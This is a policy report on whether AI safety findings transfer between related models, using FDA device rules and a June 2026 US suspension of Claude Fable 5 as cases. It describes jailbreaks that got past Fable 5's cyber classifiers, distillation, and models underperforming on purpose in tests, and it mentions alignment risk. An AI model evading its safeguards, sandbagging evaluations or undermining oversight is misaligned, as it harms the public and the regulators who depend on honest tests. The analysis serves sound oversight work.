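# Should safety findings about one AI model apply to all similar models?

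## What a safety finding covers, and how medical devices are regulated

A safety finding is a result, favourable or unfavourable, from a test, an incident or an investigation that bears on whether an AI model is safe. It usually comes from one model, but developers release new versions every few months, other companies adapt those versions for their own products, and rivals build similar systems. A regulator who learns something about one model therefore has to decide whether it applies to the others. Medical device regulators have faced the same decision for half a century, and much of the evidence on how to make it comes from them.

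In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests model A, a widely used chatbot, and finds that it writes working malicious software when the user presents the request as a bug report. Model B is a copy of A that a hospital supplier has trained further to summarise patients' notes. Model C is the next version of A, due out in a month. Model D comes from a rival company and scores about as well as A on the usual tests. Nobody has tried the bug-report method on B, C or D. Should the regulator restrict them? And if the laboratory had found A safe, could B go on sale without its own tests?

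A regulator could judge each model on its own evidence, so that a finding about one model applies only to that model. It could instead regulate whole classes of models, such as all those above some level of capability or all those meant for hospitals, whether or not anyone has tested each member. Or it could apply a finding about one model to another once somebody has shown that the two are similar in the respects that matter.

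### Versions, copies and lineage

A product's name is a poor guide to what a tester examined. The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. Developers add safeguards, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests or answers and block some of them, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A model version is one fixed set of weights plus the safeguards the developer releases with it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the European Union's voluntary rulebook for the most capable models, also counts a model with access to different tools as a different version. That seems right, since a model that can run code can do harm that it could not do through conversation alone.

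Two versions of a model can have the same weights and still perform differently. On 9 June 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of both, states that they have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both. By 11 June Anthropic had changed how one group of Fable 5's safeguards behaved and revised the card to match, which strictly speaking created a new version under the same name.

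A derivative is a model that somebody makes by changing another. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which is how the supplier made B. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Compressing stores the weights less precisely, or drops some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Distilling trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. Unlike the other methods, it doesn't require the older model's weights, and ordinary paid access can be enough. One of Fable 5's classifiers exists to detect attempts at distillation.

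A model's lineage is the record of which models it was made from. B's lineage is short and clear. C may be A with more training or a new model trained from scratch, and only its developer knows which. D supposedly has no connection with A, but if its developers distilled A in breach of the terms of service, they have strong reason to hide it. Lineage can be complicated even when nobody hides anything. For example, Anthropic reports that the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included synthetic data generated by other models.

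### Four kinds of finding

"A writes malicious software when the request looks like a bug report" combines at least three findings: A can write such software, A is inclined to do so when asked in a certain way, and the filter that should have caught the exchange missed it. If a criminal had already used the trick against a real company, there would also be an incident to investigate. These findings are about different things, and they do not all apply to the same models.

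What a model can do depends mainly on its weights, but also on its tools and the skill of the person using it. A successful demonstration is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls for developers to guard against both. Safeguards can also distort results, so a test of cybersecurity skill on Fable 5 would largely measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore chose which version to use for each test, using Mythos 5 to learn what the weights could do and Fable 5 to learn what the public would encounter.

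Tendencies differ from abilities. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) as an example of what the European code calls a propensity. Tendencies also come from the weights, but instructions can alter them a good deal. Anthropic found that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and largely fixed the problem by rewriting its own app's system prompt, without changing the weights. A company that builds a different product on those weights writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume that its users get the fix.

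Shared weights don't determine whether a finding about safeguards applies to another model. Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets past Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. This is a problem for Fable 5 but matters little for Mythos 5, which has identical weights, because Anthropic has already lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5's vetted partners. The choice of partners protects the public from misuse of Mythos 5, and the wording has no effect on that choice. A rival's model with entirely different weights could have the same weakness if the rival built its filter in the same way.

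But developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that safeguard is in the weights. If the bug-report trick worked because A's refusal training had gaps, B may well have inherited them. B may also have lost some of the refusals that A did have, since further training can weaken them. So before anyone applies a finding about a broken safeguard to another model, they need to know whether the safeguard was in the weights.

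Incidents are the hardest to interpret, because the weights, the safeguards, the tools, the user's purpose and the setting could all have contributed to the harm. Until someone has worked out the cause, no one can tell which other models the incident concerns, and regulators may have to act before then. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer's first report on a serious incident is normally due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and need not yet include a root cause analysis. An official who reads that first report about A would have to decide what to do about B, C and D without knowing whether the fault was in anything they share with A.

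### Passing on good news and bad news

Transferring a finding means taking what was found about one model, A, and applying it to another, B. A favourable finding usually lets B skip some testing, while an unfavourable one leads the regulator to issue a warning about B or restrict it. If a favourable finding is transferred wrongly, patients' notes go through a model with a fault that nobody looked for. Wrongly transferring an unfavourable one deprives the hospital of a sound product, and the supplier is penalised for someone else's error. Developers have an obvious interest in seeking the first kind of transfer and resisting the second, so some can be expected to describe B as practically identical to A when A has passed and as a wholly separate product when A has failed.

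The two kinds of transfer also need different evidence. Suppose model A can write malicious software, and model B is a copy of A fine-tuned to summarise medical notes. B very probably can write it too, because training on medical notes is not a way to remove that skill. If A cannot write malicious software, B probably cannot either, but a copy fine-tuned on malicious code might. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability therefore applies to its copies more reliably than a finding that it lacks one. Neither kind of finding transfers well for external classifiers, because B's supplier may use a different filter or none.

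It also matters which of two similar models was tested. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 resists malicious attacks when it works as an agent, and extended the result to Fable 5. This was fairly safe, because the two models have the same weights and Fable 5 only adds protection. Extending a reassuring cybersecurity score from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would be reckless, because the added protection could account for the score. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that evaluations of biological risk have largely concentrated on standard public release and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. Favourable findings are therefore most plentiful for the version with the most protection.

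Releasing a model can change its risk even when its weights stay the same. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic assessed alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The company observed that making Fable 5 generally available opened new routes to harm, including undermining research at other AI developers and decisions inside major governments, though it still judged the overall risk very low. Findings about how dangerous a model is, unlike findings about what it can do, therefore depend partly on who has access to it.

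### How the United States regulates medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes Class I devices as having minimal potential for harm; an elastic bandage is typical. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Class III covers implants, life-sustaining devices, and anything that might present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. All three classes are subject to general controls such as registration, labelling rules and good manufacturing practice, and higher classes face more requirements.

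Most Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective for its intended use. Most Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker compares the new device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent, meaning close enough in use, technology and safety for the new one to be sold without premarket approval. If they are, the FDA "clears" the device, which is distinct from "approving" it. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* says a decision usually comes within 90 days. A cleared device may then serve as a predicate for another, and a series of such comparisons forms a predicate chain. A maker who later changes a cleared device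 must file again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but the maker decides whether it could.

The predicate may be a competitor's product, so in the invented case both C and D could seek entry by comparison with A. This is already the normal route for medical AI. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list had come through 510(k). The FDA does review performance data when the new device's technology differs from the predicate's, so Kim slightly overstates the case in describing the pathway as having no testing requirements. But the comparison can still replace a full demonstration that the new device is safe.

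A device's risk class normally depends on its category, which the FDA defines mainly by medical purpose. Poorly drawn categories limit how well the rules for a class can work. Kim points out that a simple clamp for holding a patient's head still shares a category, and so a risk class, with the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults killed patients in the 1980s.

When something goes wrong with a device after sale, there may be a recall. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recall is any correction or removal that deals with a device in violation of the law, including a repair, a new label or a notice to patients. Companies start most recalls themselves, and the FDA has rarely had to compel one. If a company knows that a group of products has a problem but cannot predict which individual devices it will affect, it may recall the entire lot, model or product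 line. This is an example of unfavourable transfer, because the recall includes units that nobody has found faulty but that belong to the same group.

Device classes are easy to confuse with recall classes because both are numbered I to III, but in opposite directions. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, while a Class I device is the least risky kind.

| | Applied to a device | Applied to a recall |
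|---|---|---|
| Class I | Lowest risk, lightest controls | Reasonable chance of serious health problems or death |
| Class II | Moderate risk | Temporary or reversible harm, or a slight chance of serious harm |
| Class III | Highest risk, usually needs premarket approval | Unlikely to cause any health problem |

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Medical devices are a useful comparison because a single regulator has used all three answers at the same time. It judges a product on its own evidence under premarket approval, sets controls for whole categories through risk classes, and under 510(k) lets findings about one product apply to another that someone has shown to be similar. The risks may also be comparable. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, concluded that foundation models (large, multipurpose models like those behind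 chatbots) are at least as complex as Class III devices and more novel, with risks potentially as severe.

The same study warns that medical devices, unlike many AI models, are not general-purpose. The FDA assesses whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use, and a pacemaker does not turn out to have unrelated abilities after release. An AI model can, so a finding about A as a writing assistant may be of little value once people use A to run a company's servers.

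Another difference is that an inspector can often see how a physical device works. Kim argues that form tends to follow function in such devices, so two clamps of similar design will probably behave alike. A neural network's design does not reveal its function in this way. Engineers have used one design, the convolutional network, to recognise speech, classify images and identify neutrino collisions. Even the same design and the same data can yield different models if training presents the data in a different order. A and D could still behave alike, because common training data or a hidden lineage could make them similar in ways their designs would not show, but someone has to test them to find out. The Therac-25 is an intermediate case between the clamp and the chatbot. Kim attributes the deaths to software that its makers carried over from an earlier machine without fully checking that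 it suited the new one.

The last difference is how quickly the products change. A physical device generally keeps its design for years, and the law requires a new comparison after a significant change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, is dated 1 September 2026, 84 days after Fable 5 came out. A 510(k) review of Fable 5 that began on its release date and took the usual 90 days would not have been finished by then.

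## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models after receiving a report about a fault in one of them. It took no action against several others that could do the same thing. Officials have not published their full reasons, so people still disagree about what the government found and why the finding applied only to those two models.

### From release to return

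Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, when Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic warned that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

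Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower problem. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had flagged the problem to the government. Amazon has not confirmed this.

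At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the main demand, which was that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign destination or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

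Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

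### What other models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. While reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, the company tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and the government restricted none of them.

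Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its post omits the prompts and the number of attempts each model needed. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that needs fifty. There is some outside support from Katie Moussouris, the head of a cybersecurity firm, who read the Amazon paper after Anthropic showed it to her. She thought the researchers had simply drawn out abilities that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

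The tests support two separate findings, which the word "jailbreak" combines. Fable 5 could find these flaws, as could many other models. Its safeguards also failed to stop it, which was true only of Fable 5 because the other models found the flaws without anybody having to bypass anything. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block a lot of probably harmless work, as a safety margin around harmful work. Only a model that blocks a task can have a jailbreak for it, so a regulator who counts bypasses will find more fault with a strict model than with one that answers the same request freely.

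### Which models should the order have covered?

The Amazon report could have justified action against several different groups of models, depending on what the government thought the danger was.

| Scope | Models covered | Principle that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | The version whose safeguards failed | A broken safeguard counts only against the version that relies on it |
| Shared weights | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The danger is in the weights, so every version built on them is suspect |
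| Shared behaviour | Fable 5 and at least the eight other models in the tests | An output is equally dangerous whichever model produces it |
| Shared capability | Every model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 | Any safeguard can fail, so what matters is what its failure would release |

Lutnick's order matched the second row, which is the hardest to derive from the Amazon report. The report was about a filter that Mythos 5's users did not face, so it contained no new information about Mythos 5. At most, a good enough trick for getting past the filter would let people use Fable 5 as a substitute for Mythos 5, which would be a reason to restrict Fable 5.

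Concern about who was using Mythos 5 would better explain why it was included. Semafor's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which could have allowed the group to distill the model. Outsiders had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model once, in April, using information from a data breach. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks use from inside China.

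The sequence in which the models returned fits this explanation. In his second letter, Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it, and restored Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. Fable 5 returned four days later. If the government had been concerned about weak filters in both models, it would have made little sense to release Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, first. The government may well have had two separate findings, a bypass in Fable 5 and a doubt about access to Mythos 5, and put both in one letter. In that case, it judged each model on its own evidence, and the shared weights mattered less than the suspension order suggested.

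The choice of legal tool probably also affected the scope. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the measures company-specific and unprecedented. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter is attractive because it takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule requires. The government could in principle have put a whole category of models on its export control list. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. And no US export control could have kept foreigners from using Kimi K2.7, which is not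 American.

It is also unclear whether the letter was lawful. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an "export", since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but he applied the order to all foreign nationals and did not say which military uses the models made possible. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

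### Would the same standard have stopped every release?

On the evening of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company wrote that such a standard, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The argument assumes that every model has narrow jailbreaks, and the evidence for that is good. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, describes jailbreaks as a basic weakness of machine learning. It notes that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a far more serious failure than the one Anthropic admitted to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the safety organisation FAR.AI's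 July tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the tests don't settle how the June version would have done. Still, a rule that withdrew every model with a known bypass would have affected several of Anthropic's competitors at least as much.

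But the administration may not have been applying that rule. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology and formerly the White House's AI chief, gave its side the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused. According to Sacks, they then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the fault. Sacks was relaying what he had heard in conversations inside and outside government, and Anthropic denied that the fault was serious. If he was right, the standard was much narrower than the one Anthropic attacked, and would apply only when a model has exceptional hacking skills, somebody finds a bypass,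 and the developer will not fix it. Such a standard would stop very few releases, and would help explain why OpenAI received no such letter about GPT-5.5, a weaker model.

The administration had other points in its favour. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from the public because of its hacking skills. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the danger from advanced AI and asked for mandatory testing. Officials may also have had more evidence than Anthropic saw. The company understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, whereas CNAS mentions reports of successful attempts by researchers at Amazon and several other companies.

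The closest thing to an official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to Congress. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, as the place where such evaluations are done. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to. Kessler's explanation fits a rule about capability better than a rule about one way of bypassing the safeguards. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the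 new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, unless the researchers reached that view only after the order.

### Does a bypass matter more on a stronger model?

The best defence of singling out Fable 5 is that the same bypass can have different consequences on different models. If a wording gets past the filters of both Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5, it can release only what Haiku can do on the first, but on Fable it might produce a routine result today and next week an attack that only a handful of human experts could have designed. Anthropic's comparison tests covered the results in Amazon's report, so they cannot show what else the technique might have released. An official who had received the report only a few days earlier had reason to worry about this.

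Testers could check this worry by trying the Amazon technique on Fable 5 with tasks that Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the filter, can complete and Opus 4.8, a weaker model, cannot. If Fable 5 completed some of them, the bypass would be more dangerous on Fable 5 than on any of the eight other models, and restricting Fable 5 alone would be reasonable. If it completed none, the filter would still be blocking the abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos and bypassed only the safety margin, but it has not published a test of this kind.

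Even if the worry was justified, it does not explain why the order applied to only one company. If the danger grows with capability, rival models of similar strength should have faced the same treatment, but Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the government reportedly had no such plans. However, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. The administration may therefore have been moving informally towards the approach in the last row of the table.

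Cato objects to this informality. It argues that nobody outside government knows what made these models too dangerous to release or safe enough to return, and that a nominally voluntary scheme, set up by an executive order of 2 June, had become a disguised licensing system. Cato also opposes an FDA for AI, but it concedes that the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A formal process would also give a company published reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order while Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over an earlier dispute. This made it easy to suspect a grudge, although Sacks denied any connection. Published reasons would have made that suspicion easier to check and let other developers see whether the finding applied to them.

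Anthropic has since proposed a threshold for blocking models. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it put at least 50 people at imminent risk of death or serious harm, or threatened at least $1 billion in property damage. Nothing published about the Amazon report describes a risk close to that level. The threshold would have prevented the suspension of Fable 5 in June, but it might also stop a government from acting on a serious weakness before anyone had exploited it.

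### Scoring jailbreaks

The dispute also led to an attempt to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began work on a shared score, and it published a fuller draft in early July. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

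- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives an example from each end of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

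If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have helped attackers a great deal, but finding the same flaw today gives them nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

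Assessors therefore need to know what other models and tools can do before they can score a jailbreak. Based on Anthropic's own test results, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably have scored zero. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which helped write the scoring system, but a separate four-part scheme that CNAS published days earlier also treats a jailbreak as less severe if what it unlocks is already available elsewhere.

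The comparison point can move quickly. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined a Chinese model with strong abilities to build complete software exploits. Its developer had released the weights for anyone to download, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that released the same abilities would have scored high in June, but by October an assessor could reasonably have scored it much lower, even though Fable 5 had not become any safer.

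Comparing a model with the available alternatives is sensible when deciding about that model alone, since withdrawing Fable 5 achieves little if attackers can download an equivalent. The same method can be badly misleading when the decision covers a whole class of models. If five companies each had a model that the same jailbreak made capable of expert hacking, and no other tool had that ability, an assessor who compared each model with the other four would find no capability gain in any of them. All five jailbreaks would score zero, even though fixing all five would take the ability away from attackers. A regulator considering action against a class should instead compare the class with what would remain available if every model in it were fixed or withdrawn. Downloadable models such as GLM-5.3 would count as remaining, because nobody can recall the copies.

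By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Capability gain is still one of its criteria.

A shared scale doesn't settle who should do the scoring. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that the companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the findings are, and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. CNAS proposes giving the scoring to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. In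 June, the public comparison across models came from Anthropic, which was defending its own product.

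## The case for judging each model on its own evidence

The narrowest answer to the question of how far the June order should have reached is Fable 5 alone, because a finding counts only for the model on which somebody made it. The argument for this rule has three premises:

1. Whether a model is safe depends on how it behaves.
2. Two models that developers built in similar ways may still behave differently.
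3. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting two models whether they will.

If all three premises are true, only tests on the model itself can show that it is safe. The first premise is hard to dispute, provided that "behaves" covers the safeguards and tools as well as the weights. Critics mostly ask how much similar models differ, and whether they differ enough to justify so much testing.

### Catheters and drugs

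Kim's article on medical AI gives the fullest version of the argument. Doctors can assess the risks of some products by inspecting them. A doctor who wants to put a long intravenous catheter somewhere its maker never intended can check whether its diameter, pressure and flow rate suit the new site, because little else about the catheter matters. Inspection isn't enough for drugs. The FDA approved Adderall for attention deficit disorder, and researchers learned from trials that it also suppresses appetite. One doctor later prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. Nobody could have predicted the appetite suppression from the drug's intended mechanism, or worked out a safe dose for weight loss without more trials.

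Ordinary software is closer to the catheter in this respect. A programmer writes each function for a purpose, so a reviewer can read the code and check it. Kim compares neural networks to drugs. Engineers choose a network's layout, but training sets the weights, and the effect of each weight depends on many others. Kim makes an exception for simple linear models, such as a line of best fit, where each weight has a separate effect and the same data always produce the same result. A reviewer could therefore assess a hospital's linear risk score by inspecting its weights, but could not assess a chatbot that way.

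Under the 510(k) statute, the same intended use and the same technological characteristics are together grounds for equivalence. But two networks can share those characteristics and still perform differently, so Kim concludes that the comparison has no objective relevance to how an AI model performs.

The premises do not fully support that conclusion. Even if a shared design does not guarantee similar behaviour, it can make similar behaviour much more likely, and regulators often act on likelihoods. The strength of the argument depends on how much models with a common origin vary, which researchers have measured.

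### Training the same model again

Kim's main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To use BERT for a particular task, engineers add a small final layer with random starting weights and then fine-tune the whole model. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues did this 2,100 times across four tasks in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). Within each task, they changed only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The final layer held about 2,000 of the model's 340 million weights.

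On the three tasks with small training sets (2,500 to 8,600 examples), the standard deviation of the scores was between 6 and 10 points. Some runs did only about as well as always guessing the most common answer. On the fourth task, which had 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. So Kim is right that a trivial change can have a drastic effect, but the effect was very small on the task with plentiful training data.

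The variation between runs also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on one of the same small tasks. After allowing for noise from the limited set of test questions, the estimated standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Someone who assumed the larger model was as stable as the smaller one would have underestimated its variation by a factor of about ten.

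Differences like these don't always appear in ordinary test scores, so a regulator can't rely on comparing scores to find them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the copies on sentences where matching the words gives the wrong answer. For example, if a doctor visited a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

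This is the most worrying of the BERT results for safety, because dangerous failures often occur in unusual cases, and anyone comparing only standard scores would have judged all 100 copies equivalent. But testing each copy separately would have missed the fault too, unless the tests had included such sentences. Any two copies also agreed on 93.1% of the standard questions on average. Every copy got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong, so for those questions a finding about one copy would have been correct for all of them.

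### Does safety survive fine-tuning?

BERT is an old model, and these experiments measured accuracy. More recent work examines whether a chatbot still refuses dangerous requests after somebody has fine-tuned it on harmless material, which is closer to the hospital supplier's situation with model B.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral. They trained each on two sets of general questions and answers that contained nothing about safety, using five different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). They then gave every copy 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

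The share rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model with the same data and settings fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different results, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. One test run is therefore a poor basis for saying one copy is safer than another. Llama lost much less of its safety when the team fine-tuned it on its own answers to the same questions, so the content of the new data seems to matter more than the process of fine-tuning.

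Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, show that a regulator would often be wrong to presume, from a rise in every case, that a fine-tuned copy refuses less than the original. They wrote 1,000 harmless exchanges in English, translated them into eight other languages, and used them to fine-tune six small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They tested 357 models, including the originals and versions with different settings, in both English and the language of the fine-tuning.

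After fine-tuning, Google's smallest model often fulfilled twice as many unsafe requests. Alibaba's smallest model generally fulfilled fewer, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, possibly because fine-tuning had damaged it. Google's larger model fulfilled four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese after being fine-tuned in that language. Yet fine-tuning it in languages other than English generally made it stricter in English, so a supplier who tested only in English could have missed the problem. Scores for general ability were not a consistent warning sign either.

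Hawkins and colleagues chose settings that change a model quickly, although gentler settings also altered its refusals. The models in both studies had at most about 7 billion weights, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models.

Both teams also made the copies themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead used 15 public tests to compare 12 publicly available models with the Llama or Alibaba Qwen model each was related to. On a 100-point scale for handling harmful requests safely, the Llama group scored 4.9 points below the original on average. That average includes a version of Llama from before its instruction training, which is not really a derivative. Without it, the average loss was about 3.1 points, and individual results ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 better. The Qwen group was slightly safer than its original on average.

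The published descriptions were a poor guide to these results. A Qwen derivative for writing code lost 13.5 points, while one trained on harmful examples lost only 2.7. A third gained 18.5 points but became far more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Han and Takahashi also tried a form of inspection, looking for the pattern inside each model that goes with refusing and measuring how closely it matched the original model's. The closeness of the match was only weakly related to how well the derivative had kept its overall performance. This supports the third premise, that inspection can't yet replace testing, but it is only one measure on 20 models. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and included some that were unsafe by design.

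The evidence for the second premise is therefore good for refusals. Harmless fine-tuning often changes them, and the size and sometimes the direction of the change are hard to predict. A favourable finding about A's refusals should therefore not be carried over to B when the supplier makes it. These studies give no similar reason to drop an unfavourable finding about A's dangerous abilities.

### A safety document for each release

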